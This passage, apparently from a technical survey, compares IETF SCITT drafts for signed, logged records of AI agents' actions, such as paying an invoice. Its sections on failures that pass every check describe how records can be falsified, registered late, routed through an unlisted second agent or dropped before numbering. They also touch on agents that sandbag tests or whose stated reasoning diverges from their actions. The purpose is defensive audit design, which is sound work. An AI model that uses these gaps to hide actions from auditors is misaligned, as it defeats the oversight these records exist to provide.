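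Toraman lets the company use a keyed hash, so that outsiders without the secret key can't guess an amount such as 480 euros from its hash. The supplier needs the key to check the amount. If the company uses one key for all its records, as Toraman's design allows, the supplier could also use it to guess the amounts in other suppliers' records.

An action receipt can be valid without being a valid SCITT statement. Toraman recommends but does not require the issuer and subject fields in the protected header, and a SCITT service would refuse a record without them.

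### One record for a whole session

*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed record that covers one session. The record contains the full conversation as an ordered list of messages, tool calls, tool results, the model's reasoning and system events. Each tool call can have an identifier that connects it to its result. For coding agents, the record can also show which lines of which files the agent wrote. This description is based on the version of 24 February 2026, which had an expiry date of 28 August.

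The record contains the full content, so an investigator can read the supplier's email, the agent's reasoning about it and the payment request that followed. With a chain of hashes, this is possible only if someone has kept the originals. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele want investigators to be able to find mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions, or signs that it deliberately performed worse in tests than in normal use. They note that the visible reasoning may differ from what actually produced an action.

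A session record is less suited to a dispute over one payment. If the agent handled 300 invoices in the session, the supplier cannot verify the signature without the whole record, which also covers the other 299. The record is also normally signed at the end of the session, so the company can edit earlier entries until then.

Another weakness of the format in a SCITT log is that it puts a summary of the session in the unprotected header, so the summary never reaches the log. The summary contains the session's identifier, the agent's vendor, and the start and end times. The company would have to copy it into the protected header to make it part of the evidence.

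### One hash for a whole run

G (2026), in *COGITATOR Witness Protocol*, keeps the full content but registers only a hash. The version of April 2026 had an expiry date of 11 October. After each run, the agent software produces a bundle of eight files, including a trace of the agent's steps and a transcript of its tool calls. It calculates one value for the bundle:

1. Hash each of six content files.
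2. List the six hashes in a manifest, and add a hash of the list.
3. Hash the manifest. The result is the witness root.

The company signs the witness root and the run's identifier as one SCITT statement, with the agent as subject. A run with 900 tool calls therefore needs only one log entry. Despite its name, the protocol involves no independent witness.

The transcript includes blocked calls as "phantom entries". If a rule stopped the agent from paying 4,800 euros, the entry would contain the full request, the rule and the reason. The software must also record a hash of the policy file before the first tool call, so the company cannot later claim that a different policy applied to the run. If the company had no policy file, every call counts as allowed.

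A supplier who wants to check one payment may not need the whole bundle. One file in the bundle lists the hash of every tool call, allowed or blocked, in order. With that list, the manifest and the entry for the payment, the supplier can recompute the witness root without seeing the other calls. The list is just under 60 kilobytes for 900 calls. G describes only a check of the complete bundle, but the structure permits this shorter check.

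G also requires that replaying the run with the same inputs and random seed produce the same witness root. The hashed files include the run's start and finish times, so the replay software would have to copy the original times instead of recording its own. A successful replay shows that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded steps, but it cannot show that the bank gave the answer in the transcript.

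Tokachi Kamimura's VeritasChain Protocol, a SCITT profile for automated trading, groups records into batches instead. According to Mih, each batch has a Merkle root, which an anchor record ties to an outside log. If a trading firm placed 10,000 orders a minute and closed a batch every minute, it would need one anchor a minute, and the proof for a single order would take at most 14 hashes. The firm can still alter the records in a batch until it anchors that batch.

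### How to record a refusal

Mih and G record a refusal after it happens, whereas Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, has the AI system record the request first. The draft, last updated on 24 October 2026, covers requests to generate text, images or other content. Kamimura cites an incident in January 2026 in which the AI system Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider said its safeguards were working, and outsiders could not check whether the system was refusing any requests.

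The system creates an ATTEMPT record before any safety check begins, with a hash of the prompt in place of the prompt. It later adds one of three outcomes: DENY, GENERATE or ERROR. Each outcome refers to its attempt, and an auditor can check that

attempts = denials + generations + errors

If the log has 1,000 attempts, 40 denials, 950 generations and 8 errors, two attempts have no recorded outcome. The auditor can see which two and ask about them. They may be waiting for a human reviewer, or the provider may have left out two results it didn't want to show.

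The equation still holds if the provider removes an attempt together with its outcome, or never records either. Registering attempts promptly makes removal harder, because the attempt is in the log before the provider knows the outcome. Kamimura recommends registration within seconds for the most demanding uses but accepts daily registration for voluntary uses. With daily registration, a provider could review the day's records and delete embarrassing attempts and their outcomes before registering the rest.

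The same method would suit agent actions. The company would register the agent's request to pay before checking it against company rules, then register the verdict. This requires an extra record per action, and the first record is of little use unless it reaches the log quickly.

Two other drafts from July 2026 deal with agents directly. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) defines a signed decision to allow, deny or challenge an action before the agent sends it. The decision is tied to the exact bytes of the request, so permission to pay 480 euros does not cover any other amount. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) defines signed digests of steps that an agent system refused. The operator can register these digests with a SCITT service.

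A record of each action seems more useful for the supplier's dispute than a record of a session or a run, because the supplier can check it without handling other people's data. Any payment record would also benefit from Mih's distinction between a sent payment and a confirmed one. But all these records come from the operator's side, and a statement signed by the bank would be better evidence that the money arrived.

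| Format | Unit of record | Signer | Order | Refusals | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentInteractionRecord | One material action | Agent operator | Sequence number and hash chain for each agent | No matching outcome | Mostly hashes, with optional summaries |
| Agent Action Capsule | One verdict or later outcome | Any holder of a key; a separate statement for the log | Link to one earlier Capsule | A record for every refusal | Verdicts in the clear, sensitive data as hashes; only the identifier in the log |
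| Action receipt | One action | Agent operator | Sequence number and hash chain for each group of records | In the verdict field | Verdict in the clear, parameters as hashes |
| Verifiable agent conversation | One session | Whoever records the session | Position in the session | No separate entry type | Full text |
| COGITATOR bundle | One run | Whoever registers the run | List of hashes in order | Phantom entries | Full text in the bundle, one hash in the log |
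| AI refusal event | One request or one outcome | AI system | Times, and a link from outcome to request | DENY records | Prompt as a hash |

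## What does a registered agent record leave unproved?

The supplier now has a signed record that the company's agent paid invoice 2207, and a receipt for that record. Both pass every check. But a dispute about the payment can turn on any of five claims, and SCITT supports only three of them:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The company signed this record | The signature |
| The record has not changed since | The signature and the receipt |
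| The record was in the log by a given time | The receipt |
| The record is true | Nothing in SCITT |
| No record is missing | Nothing in SCITT |

The three supported claims have conditions. The signature identifies the company only if nobody has stolen the company's key and someone has matched that key to the company's name. Anyone who uses the registration time relies on the service to report it accurately. Birkholz and colleagues define this time as the moment when the service adds the statement to its log, but they don't require the receipt to include a field for it. If the receipt has no such field, the supplier can only say that the record was in the log by the day the receipt arrived.

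Birkholz and colleagues write that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and that registration proves only that the issuer produced them. They also note that issuers can refuse to register their statements or register only some, so a record may be incomplete. Yet they list "a complete history of statements" about a component among the things SCITT helps a customer confirm, and they suggest that relying parties use the subject to ensure completeness. A search by subject, however, cannot find statements that the issuer did not register.

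"The record is true" also covers several claims, each of which can be false on its own. In the August 2026 revision of the draft on action receipts, Toraman separates three: a named person approved this exact action beforehand, a downstream system reported success, and the intended effect occurred. For the invoice, these would be the manager's approval of 480 euros, the bank's confirmation, and the money in the supplier's account. A verdict of "executed" in an action receipt records only that the company's side sent the payment or tried to, so it establishes none of the three.

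### Four failures that pass every check

A registered record can state a false amount. If an agent pays 480 euros and the company signs a record of 840, the signature and receipt are still valid, and witnesses find nothing wrong because the log has only one version. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of falsification on a coding agent. They gave the agent's software a hash chain over its own record, then made the software falsify that record during the run. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28.

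An agent can make a payment that nobody records, even when nobody is dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, without modification. In 19 of 28 runs, it saved records that looked complete and orderly but were missing tool calls. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

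A registered agent record doesn't prove that the company has no other agents. Suppose a company registers everything that agent ap-7 does but makes awkward payments through another agent, ap-8, which it never mentions to the transparency service. In Emirdag's draft, the company assigns the agents' identifiers and each identifier has its own chain, so ap-7's chain has no faults and doesn't reveal that ap-8 exists. An auditor would need a list of all the company's agents from someone else, such as the bank that issued their credentials.

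**Late registration.** A registered record doesn't prove when a payment was made. Suppose the agent pays on Monday, and the company writes the record on Friday, after learning that the supplier has complained. If the company gives Friday as the time of both payment and capture, the two times agree, so the record meets Emirdag's 300-second limit and the custodian accepts it. The receipt shows only that the company signed the record no later than Friday, and the link to the previous record shows only that the company signed this one later.

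In all four cases, the company has still committed to an account it cannot quietly change. If the bank later shows a payment of 480 euros on Monday, the company has to explain why it signed a record with an amount of 840 euros or a date of Friday. This is useful, but someone has to produce the conflicting evidence.

### Do sequence numbers reveal an omission?

Numbering the records seems to remedy omissions. Suppose the company's software numbers the payment 8,112 and the agent's next action 8,113, and someone then deletes the payment record from the queue. The custodian receives 8,113 directly after 8,111 and refuses it. The chain stops until the company supplies a record numbered 8,112.

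The company has the signing key, so it can supply any record it likes. For example, it can relabel the next action as 8,112, link it to 8,111 and sign it again. It can reassign a number undetected until someone else has seen the original record. If the supplier already holds a signed record 8,112 for 480 euros, a different record 8,112 in the log would reveal the change.

If the software never numbered the payment, there is nothing to relabel. The next action simply becomes 8,112.

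Emirdag nevertheless argues that a gap in the numbers or an odd timestamp "provides evidence of suppression even if the pipeline itself is compromised". The pipeline is the software that captures actions and prepares the records. The claim holds against an intruder who can delete numbered records but cannot get replacements signed, but not against one who controls the pipeline from the start and can drop the payment record before it gets a number. Emirdag requires the company to keep its signing key in separate hardware, which prevents the intruder from copying the key, but the hardware will presumably sign whatever the pipeline sends it. Letting the custodian assign the numbers doesn't help either, since the payment record never reaches the custodian, and the timestamps would show only a few minutes without recorded activity.

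If the company shows an auditor records 0 to 8,111 and withholds the later ones, the chain still has no gap. Toraman's revision addresses this with a checkpoint, a separately signed note of the newest record, but Toraman notes that the company can withhold the checkpoint too. Registration helps more, because an auditor with access to the log can see that later records exist. Toraman forbids verification software to infer from an unbroken chain that the set of records is complete, which seems right.

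*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no procedure can establish from a company's log alone that the log is complete. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent made two payments and the company recorded both. In the other, the agent made the same two payments and a third that nobody recorded. The company's log is identical in both histories, including its signatures and checkpoints. Any procedure that reads only the log must therefore give the same answer for both, and "complete" is wrong for the second. The result holds even if the company never records an action that didn't happen.

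An auditor therefore needs a record that the company does not write. If a bank record shows a payment by the agent that is missing from the log, that one entry is enough to refute a claim that the log is complete. To support the claim, however, the auditor needs an outside source that would have shown any missing payment.

Outside records of this kind can work well in practice. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger of the traffic between the agent's software and the model, separate from the software's own record, and compared the two. On one set of runs, for which they fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. An AI model that read the altered records without the ledger noticed about half of the alterations. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the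 software that wrote it.

But the researchers ran that ledger themselves. If the company ran it, the ledger would catch faulty software but not a dishonest company. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate recorders that keep their keys in protected hardware and number every tool call, message and other event that passes through them. Omitting an event would then leave a gap in the numbering, but only on the channels that the recorders cover.

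### Letting the bank sign the record

The bank is a better source on the payment than the company, since it carries out the payment and usually has little reason to misreport it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies this idea in a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs the record. Figuera calls this record a receipt, but it is the service's own account of what it did, not a SCITT receipt.

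Sello is meant to protect an agent's owner, here the company, from whoever runs the agent on its behalf, such as a hosting firm. The agent carries an authorisation token that contains the company's public encryption key and a list of logs. The token's issuer signs it, so neither the agent nor the host can substitute another key. A payment then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent sends its request with the token, and the bank checks the token's signature.
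2. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The bank writes a record with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the record with the company's key from the token.
5. It signs the encrypted record with its own key, as a COSE_Sign1 message.
6. It submits the message to one of the logs in the token's list.
7. The log returns an inclusion proof.

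To check on its agent, the company hashes the token and queries each log for entries containing that hash. For each entry, it verifies the inclusion proof, looks up the bank's key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record.

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the host's servers, the network path and all the host's logs. The attacker can read the whole public log and submit anything to it, but does not have the bank's signing key or the company's decryption key. Figuera also assumes that at least one service the agent uses is honest. Under these assumptions, the host cannot forge or alter a bank record. If a thief steals the bank's key, the company rejects any record that entered the log after the bank revoked the key. The company relies on the log's timestamp because the thief can write any time into the record itself.

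The cryptography takes little compute. On a laptop with an Apple M2 processor, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a record and 0.28 to verify one. A signed record takes 467 bytes, regardless of the request's size. The company could check 100,000 records in about 32 seconds. Figuera simulated the log within the same process, so these times exclude the network and any delay at a real log. Figuera suggests that the bank answer the agent immediately and submit the record in the background. This avoids slowing the agent, but the log may not yet contain an entry when the agent moves on.

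Applied to the four failures, a signed record from the bank does much better than the company's log:

| What the company does | What its own log contains | What the bank's record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Signs 840 euros for a payment of 480 | A valid record of 840 | A hash that matches a request for 480, not 840 |
| Omits the payment | Nothing | A payment without a company record |
| Pays through a second agent | Nothing under the first agent | A payment under another token, if someone knows to look for it |
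| Registers on Friday | A payment dated Friday | A payment dated Monday |

The second agent is the hardest case because Sello looks up records by the hash of the token. An auditor who has never heard of ap-8 doesn't have its token, so they can't search for its records. A bank statement would work better here because it lists payments by account.

### What Sello leaves open

The largest gap is participation, because an agent that uses only services without Sello leaves no trace in the log. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Services bear the cost, while the agent's owner gets the benefit. Figuera suggests that regulators could require such records, payment systems could settle only with services that issue them, or customers might pay more for them. Banks may be the easiest place to start, since they already send their customers statements.

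Sello's checks cannot detect collusion, such as a bank signing a false record to help the company. Figuera proposes comparing records from several services. If the agent ordered goods, paid for them and booked a courier, the shop, the bank and the courier should each have a record. This makes signing a false record riskier but does not guarantee that the records are true.

The log may also omit matching records from its search results, as a SCITT search service could. Sello's first version uses Sigstore's log, which may not support searches by token hash without extra software, and a separate index could be incomplete. The company could download the whole log, query several logs, or ask for a signed statement that the results are complete, but Sello implements none of these as a guarantee.

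The bank also encrypts its record for the company, so outsiders such as the supplier can't read it. If the company is under suspicion, it can decline to decrypt the record. Figuera sketches a version that a regulator could also decrypt, but has not built it. Even after decryption, the standard fields contain only a hash of the request, so the supplier needs the original request to confirm the amount.

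Figuera's message format would also need a small change, because its header lacks the issuer and subject claims that SCITT requires. A bank could add both, with the invoice as the subject, or register a plain statement that the supplier is allowed to read.

### Records from both sides

If the company sends the bank a request and only one of them records it, the other can deny having sent or received it. Signatures from both make either denial much harder.

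Some projects already let both sides sign. In Signet, as Figuera describes it, the agent's side signs and the server can also sign its response, but the parties edit the list of trusted keys by hand and use no public log. (Figuera's comparison table doesn't credit Signet with signing by the receiver, which seems to conflict with this description.) *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) defines a signed record of a tool call that the caller may co-sign.

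If both sides must sign one record, whoever signs second can refuse after seeing the result. Two separate statements avoid this problem and fit SCITT better, because a SCITT statement has one issuer. The company registers "we ordered a payment of 480 euros", the bank registers "we paid 480 euros", and both use invoice 2207 as the subject. If one side registers nothing, the other's statement is still on record.

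Someone then has to check each set of records against the other. An entry that only the company has may be an invented payment, and one that only the bank has may be an omission, but the mismatch alone proves neither. *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft about instructions that control agents, warns that a missing acknowledgement does not by itself prove non-delivery. It calls for accounts over a bounded set, so that missing and conflicting records remain visible.

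For the company, a bounded set could be all payments from one account in March. If the bank lists 412 payments and the log has 411, the agent may have made the extra payment without recording it, or an employee may have made it by hand from the same account. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case in which a mail server shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's log has three. The result is undecided because people also use the account. A separate bank credential for each agent would usually settle whether the agent made the payment.

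Zhao and colleagues also advise the parties to agree on the exact claim before examining the records. "All our agent's actions are logged" is too vague to test. The parties could instead test whether "every payment that agent ap-7 made from this account in March has a log entry with the same amount", and agree to use the bank's list of payments to decide. If the bank has lost its list for one week, the verdict for that week is "undecided".

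### Refusing to act without a receipt

Comparison finds an omission afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues also suggest that relying parties help prevent omissions by rejecting any signed statement for which they can't find a receipt from a service they trust. The company may still withhold a statement, but then it can't get any use out of it.

For a payment, the bank would have to apply this rule before it pays. A record of a completed payment cannot exist at that point, so the company has to register its order:

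1. The company signs a statement that orders 480 euros for invoice 2207.
2. It registers the statement and waits for the receipt.
3. It sends the bank the payment request, the statement and the receipt.
4. The bank checks both signatures and the inclusion proof, compares the amount and payee with the request, and pays.

This deals with most of the four failures. The agent cannot pay through this bank without a log entry, the bank catches a false amount, and the entry exists before the money moves. A payment through ap-8 also needs an entry, although a search for ap-7 will not find it. The bank still doesn't know whether the invoice is genuine. The log also shows only the payment order, so the bank should add its own record of the result.

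The rule covers only counterparties that enforce it. If one bank demands receipts and another doesn't, the company can send payments it doesn't want recorded through the second. The supplier can likewise refuse to ship until it has a receipt for the order, but that guarantees an entry only for that order.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a related check that has not yet been fully implemented. A separate program holds the agent's keys and writes a record whenever it signs or refuses a request. Before granting access, the service checks the agent's credential, a counter that must always rise, and a person's mandate setting out what the agent may do. Each request also carries the latest hash of the program's record chain. The service doesn't require a receipt from a log, but every service the agent deals with receives a hash that the company running the agent can't later contradict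 without detection.

How far refusal can reach depends on who else takes part in the action:

| Action | Who could refuse it | Reason to demand a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | The bank | Proof that the company ordered the payment |
| Order goods | The supplier | Proof of the order |
| Send an email | The recipient's mail server | Little |
| Read a customer's file | The company's own database | None that an outsider can enforce |
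| Delete a file on the company's server | The company's own server | None that an outsider can enforce |

The last two can matter as much as a payment. If the agent reads a customer's medical details without permission, the customer may never learn of it, and only the company's own system could have refused the request. Ganesan's design has the same limit. When the agent edits a file without using a credential, only the agent's own software can report the edit, and the record has to be labelled to show that. An investigator might still find a trace elsewhere, such as a backup that contains the deleted file, but nobody outside the company could have insisted on a record at the time.

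## How far have implementations and standards work got?

By July 2026, programs from different developers had exchanged agent records and checked each other's receipts, using small sets of test records. No IETF working group had yet adopted a format for recording what agents do.

The main evidence comes from a hackathon at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna. Steven Mih, who presented the results, also wrote the Agent Action Capsule, one of the formats tested. Mih's organisation, Action State Group, runs one of the two logs in the main experiment. The test files are public, so others can repeat most of the work.

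### One statement in two logs

In the main experiment, the developers registered one signed statement with both a Microsoft ledger that runs on CCF and Action State Group's log, which uses the Certificate Transparency tree. According to the IETF slides, two separately written programs, one in Python and one in Go, each verified the receipts from both services.

This is encouraging for a supplier who wants receipts from more than one service, because one program can check both receipts even though the logs work differently.

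The experiment also extends a July 2025 demonstration, described in the meeting minutes *scitt* (2025), in which services from Microsoft and DataTrails issued receipts for the same statement and a third party verified them. DataTrails uses a Merkle Mountain Range, so Microsoft's ledger has now recorded a statement in common with each of the other two types of log.

However, the 2026 test used Microsoft's own statement. The Microsoft service could not accept the statement from Mih's software, which was signed with a bare key, because Microsoft's registration policy required an issuer with a certificate-based identity. Two services can therefore follow every format correctly and still not accept the same records. An agent operator who plans to use two services should compare their policies before choosing how to sign.

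### Tests with prepared records

Seven parties took part in the wider set of tests. Most of the tests used test vectors, which are fixed inputs with known correct results. Some vectors are deliberately faulty, and the software has to reject them at a specified step.

The developers of APS, a format for agents' decisions, ran six of Mih's test vectors, and Mih's side ran 24 of theirs. All 30 gave the expected result. Mih also exchanged vectors with Glyph Zero Labs, whose records show how one agent passes authority to another. One faulty vector claimed more authority than the first agent had granted, and Mih's side confirmed that it was rejected.

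Two of the seven entries on the results slide were unfinished. In one, the two sides still had to complete a scheduled final exchange. In the other, the owners of two authorisation formats had yet to review their results.

These tests are good evidence that independent developers can implement the formats from their descriptions, but they don't show how the services perform under load. One record came from software already in use, and it became entry 166 in Action State Group's log. An agent that recorded an action every ten seconds would produce that many entries in about 28 minutes.

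The hackathon came close to testing agents at work only once, when agents from two registries negotiated and the developers registered a record that cites both. The faulty test vectors cover altered or malformed records, but not an operator that leaves out a payment or a service that shows two versions of its log.

Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute explored a different limit by combining a Capsule with a report from a virtual TPM. A TPM is a security chip that can sign a report on what a computer is running. In Sokolov's example, the log record passes verification, but the TPM's report is out of date because it wasn't produced in response to the random number the verifier just sent. Sokolov's rule is to keep the verified record, reject the claim about the computer, and report which check failed. Without such a rule, software might treat a valid receipt as evidence that the computer was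 in good order.

### What broke

The most instructive part of Mih's presentation is a list of faults:

- Twice within 24 hours, a file or code version changed after other parties had referred to it. The developers noticed only when they hashed the material again.
- Some statements identified their signer only by a short key identifier, so nobody could connect the key to an issuer without prior arrangement. Mih suggests that registration policies require a certificate chain or a way to fetch the key from the issuer's website.
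- Software has to read the type of log from the receipt's protected header only and reject types it doesn't know.
- Programs that followed slightly different rules for formatting a record produced different hashes without any warning.

The last fault affects every format. Suppose the company's software records the 480-euro payment and the manager's approval system refers to that record by its hash. If the two programs turn the record into bytes differently, they calculate different hashes. The approval then seems to belong to another payment, and an auditor cannot easily tell the mismatch from tampering.

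There are several places where the programs can diverge:

| Choice | One program | Another program |
|---|---|---|
| Order of fields | Amount first | Invoice number first |
| Empty fields | Keeps an empty "note" field | Leaves it out |
| Accented letters | Stores é as one character | Stores e and an accent |
| The record's own identifier | Removes it before hashing | Hashes it as an empty field |
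| Form of the identifier in the log | Hashes its 32 raw bytes | Hashes 64 hexadecimal characters |

One of the teams had trouble with the last row, though it looks trivial. The byte with the value 171 is written "ab" in hexadecimal, so a program that hashes the hexadecimal text hashes two bytes, 97 and 98, while a program that hashes the original byte hashes only one.

Each team had solved these problems separately. Four codebases produced identical bytes after their developers wrote down how to handle empty fields and similar cases. Without a common document, each pair of formats needs its own round of debugging, which means 21 rounds for seven formats and would be 190 for twenty.

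### A common way to bind payloads

Mih's remedy is a short standard called canonical payload binding. It would fix how an issuer turns a record into bytes and an identifier, whatever the record is about. For the payment, the company's software would:

1. remove any field that contains the record's own identifier;
2. write the remaining JSON in a canonical form, using a published rule such as the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS);
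3. hash those bytes with SHA-256 to get the identifier;
4. sign the canonical bytes as a COSE_Sign1 message, with the type of record in the protected header;
5. register the message and attach the receipt.

A verifier must recalculate the identifier, not rely on a copy sent with the message. Another record can then cite the payment by its type and identifier, even if a different vendor's software wrote that record.

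The hash envelope in RFC 9995 uses a hash of a file's exact bytes. If the company stores the payment in a database as separate fields and exports it again a year later, the new file may have different spacing and so a different hash. Using a canonical form avoids this problem. A company that keeps the original signed bytes has less need of a canonical form, and keeping them may be safer anyway.

The proposal does not cover registration policies, the web interface or what records mean. With a single verification program, an auditor could check who signed a record, whether anyone has changed it, when it existed and which other records it cites, but not whether the manager's approval covered the payment. Mih's slides on a related test likewise state that matching hashes alone never count as authorisation.

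### Does the charter allow it?

Mih argues that the SCITT group can adopt the binding standard without changing its charter. The charter excludes formats for the content of statements, and the standard defines none. Mih also points to the CCF profile, which likewise does not deal with what a statement means. The call to adopt that profile went out on 15 December 2025, and the group sent the profile to the IETF's steering group on 1 July 2026.

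The charter quotation in Mih's slides gives weaker support. It refers to a standard format for "authenticity data" that allows verification much later, and the IETF's full text describes this as data "returned from the transparent registry such as proofs". That describes the receipts a service issues, whereas the binding standard concerns the statements submitted to it. The CCF profile is also a receipt format, so it is an imperfect precedent.

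Another passage in the charter fits better. It tasks the group with standardising "payload serialization between supply chain actors", where serialisation means turning a record into bytes. The difficulty is the phrase "supply chain actors", because a model's bill of materials clearly belongs to a supply chain but a refund issued by an agent probably doesn't. A large part of the appeal of a standard that never examines the payload is that it could leave that question open.

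In July, the binding standard was still a proposal without its own draft. Mih offered to base a first version on the Capsule draft, open authorship to others, and give the group control of the text. The seven hackathon parties would supply reviewers and implementations. This would reduce some of the concern about everyone having to build on one vendor's format, though the other teams would still have to change working code.

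### Services that issue receipts

The Internet Engineering Steering Group knew of at least three implementations of the receipt format when it approved the format. IETF slides from November 2025 list two implementations in deployment, Microsoft's SCITT CCF Ledger and DataTrails Forestrie.

Microsoft's ledger is the more relevant example for seeing SCITT at work in a large company. The slides link it to Microsoft's measures to protect its Azure cloud service, from the chips upwards. SCITT's designers intended this kind of supply-chain use. The 2025 demonstration with DataTrails was also a supply-chain use, with the artifacts in a registry for packaged software. Neither example logs agents' actions.

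Action State Group's log accepts agent records. It is a reference service whose provider also wrote the main format used in it, and its entries from the hackathon are tests.

A fourth system, the Agent Name Service, is a registry of agents rather than a log of what they do. Its software library *ans-verify* checks what its documentation calls SCITT receipts, each meant to prove that an event in an agent's registration was logged. For the invoice agent ap-7, such an event could show that the agent was in the registry on a certain day, but it would contain no information about invoice 2207.

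A registry could still help with hidden agents. If banks refused payments from unregistered agents, an auditor could use the registry to learn that the company also runs ap-8.

The receipts differ from the standard format in RFC 9942, where the service signs the root of the tree. In version 0.1.4 of *ans-verify*, the service signs the registration event instead. The library calculates a root from the proof and returns it, but doesn't compare it with a signed root.

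Someone could therefore replace the hashes in the proof with random ones of the same number and length, and the receipt would still verify. The service's signature shows that it vouched for the event. To check whether the event is in the log, a user must compare the calculated root with one from another source. The developers acknowledge in code comments that the proof adds no trust to a single check, and intend the root for people who monitor the log.

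The library also stores the tree size under the label that RFC 9942 uses for inclusion proofs. Standard software would fail to read these receipts, even though they carry the standard tree's identifying number. Buyers of a product that "supports SCITT receipts" have reason to ask whether it passes the test vectors for RFC 9942.

### Where the drafts stand

After SCRAPI, which is approved and in the publication queue, the CCF profile is the furthest along of the documents in progress. IETF's *Review request* records that the working group adopted the profile and had no outstanding comments, and two outside reviewers had examined an earlier version. In July, the IETF listed a request to publish it as a proposed standard.

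The Merkle Mountain Range draft first came before the IETF at the same meeting as the CCF draft, but it has moved more slowly. Jon Geater, one of the SCITT group's two chairs, asked the group in July to adopt it. Geater described it as functionally complete, with a working open-source implementation and one open question about how to support different cryptographic algorithms. The June version by Bryce expires on 16 December 2026 unless a new one replaces it.

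Amaury Chamayou of Microsoft and Yogesh Deshpande of Arm have proposed joint statements, which would let several issuers sign the same payload and receive one receipt. For example, a component maker, a device maker and the company that deploys the device could all sign one description of the firmware. The service would have to verify every signature and apply its registration policy to each. It could not register the joint statement if any signature failed, so the format suits parties who already agree.

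| Document | Position in the process | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| CCF profile | Adopted; with the steering group since 1 July 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Merkle Mountain Range | Individual draft; Geater requested adoption in July | June 2026 |
| Joint statements | Individual proposal; its authors requested reviews in July | July 2026 |
| Canonical payload binding | Proposal without a separate draft in July | None |

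### Three futures for the SCITT group

The group's original work is nearly finished, and new proposals have arrived faster than it can take them on. At the July meeting, the chairs set out three options:

1. Finish the current drafts and close the group in an orderly way.
2. Write a new charter that covers some of the new proposals.
3. Keep an informative registry of uses and payload formats, so that other groups can build on SCITT without enlarging this one.

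Closing the group has the advantage of giving its work a clear end. The architecture and the receipt format are published, and developers can use them without permission. But the faults found at the hackathon are in the gaps between these documents, and people to fix them will be harder to find once the group's members disperse.

The registry would take little effort to set up and would help newcomers find the existing formats, but listing seven formats would not make their hashes match. The registry would work much better if the group adopted the binding standard first, because each entry could then refer to the same rules.

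Sokolov argues for a new charter that extends SCITT from software and firmware to "accountable digital actions". Under this plan, the SCITT group would write common registration policies and ensure that receipts from different logs work together. A separate group would define what it means for an agent to have a mandate or to act for someone. Mih divides the work in nearly the same way but thinks it can begin without a new charter.

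Sokolov's reading of the charter seems stronger for records of agents' actions. Mih's plan has the advantage that work on the binding standard could start at once. The two are compatible, since the group could adopt the binding standard now and discuss a wider charter afterwards.

### The proposed AUDIT group

In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session at which the IETF could consider forming a separate group. The proponents were Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, Pam Dingle of Microsoft, and Henk Birkholz, who co-wrote the SCITT architecture.

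They argue that each existing standard covers only part of the problem. OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another, covers permissions. SCITT covers registration, and the standards of the IETF's RATS group cover reports on what a computer is running. None of them connects a person's request to the chain of agents that acted on it. Making that connection would require additions to OAuth tokens and web requests, which the SCITT group could hardly make alone.

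The draft charter drew questions before the request was complete. Thomas Fossati warned of considerable overlap with four existing groups, including SCITT, and advised the proponents to consult them. Brooks (2026) asked in the email thread *Re* how users, agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that the new group would rely on identifiers from other groups and added a sentence to the charter saying so.

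The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's public history doesn't include a reason. In slides from 24 July, Mih still assigns the meaning of agent records to AUDIT "when it charters".

Related votes that week suggest why this could take time. Forkast, a news site, reported that participants in a session on communication between agents voted 154 to 51 in favour of forming a group, then 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. Such votes only indicate opinion. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) explain that the mailing list has to confirm any consensus.

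### An architecture for chains of agents

Work on AUDIT continued after the refusal. On 7 September, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) published a second version of their design as an individual draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*.

In one example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To get a refund, the traveller has to find out which of the three agents went wrong.

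The design has four types of record. In the flight case, they might contain the following:

| Record | What it captures | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, answers and approvals | The traveller asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | The authority one party gives another | The traveller's agent allows the agency's agent to book economy only |
| Authorisation transition | A change in that authority | None, because the traveller never approved a dearer ticket |
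| Action | A call that takes effect in another system | The agency's agent orders business class |

Here the records point to the agency's agent. To connect them, each request carries a trace identifier, a reference to the previous event and the chain of parties so far. This information could go in web headers or in the access token. Issuers would then not need to agree on a common subject. But companies could also use the information to link a traveller's activities across services, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a separate identifier for each service where nobody needs to link them.

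An auditing service, independent of the agent, would sign the records with its own key and register them with SCITT, which would hold them. The draft lists a SCITT registration policy and an optional search interface for auditors as future work. The search interface would fill a gap in SCRAPI, which has no search by subject.

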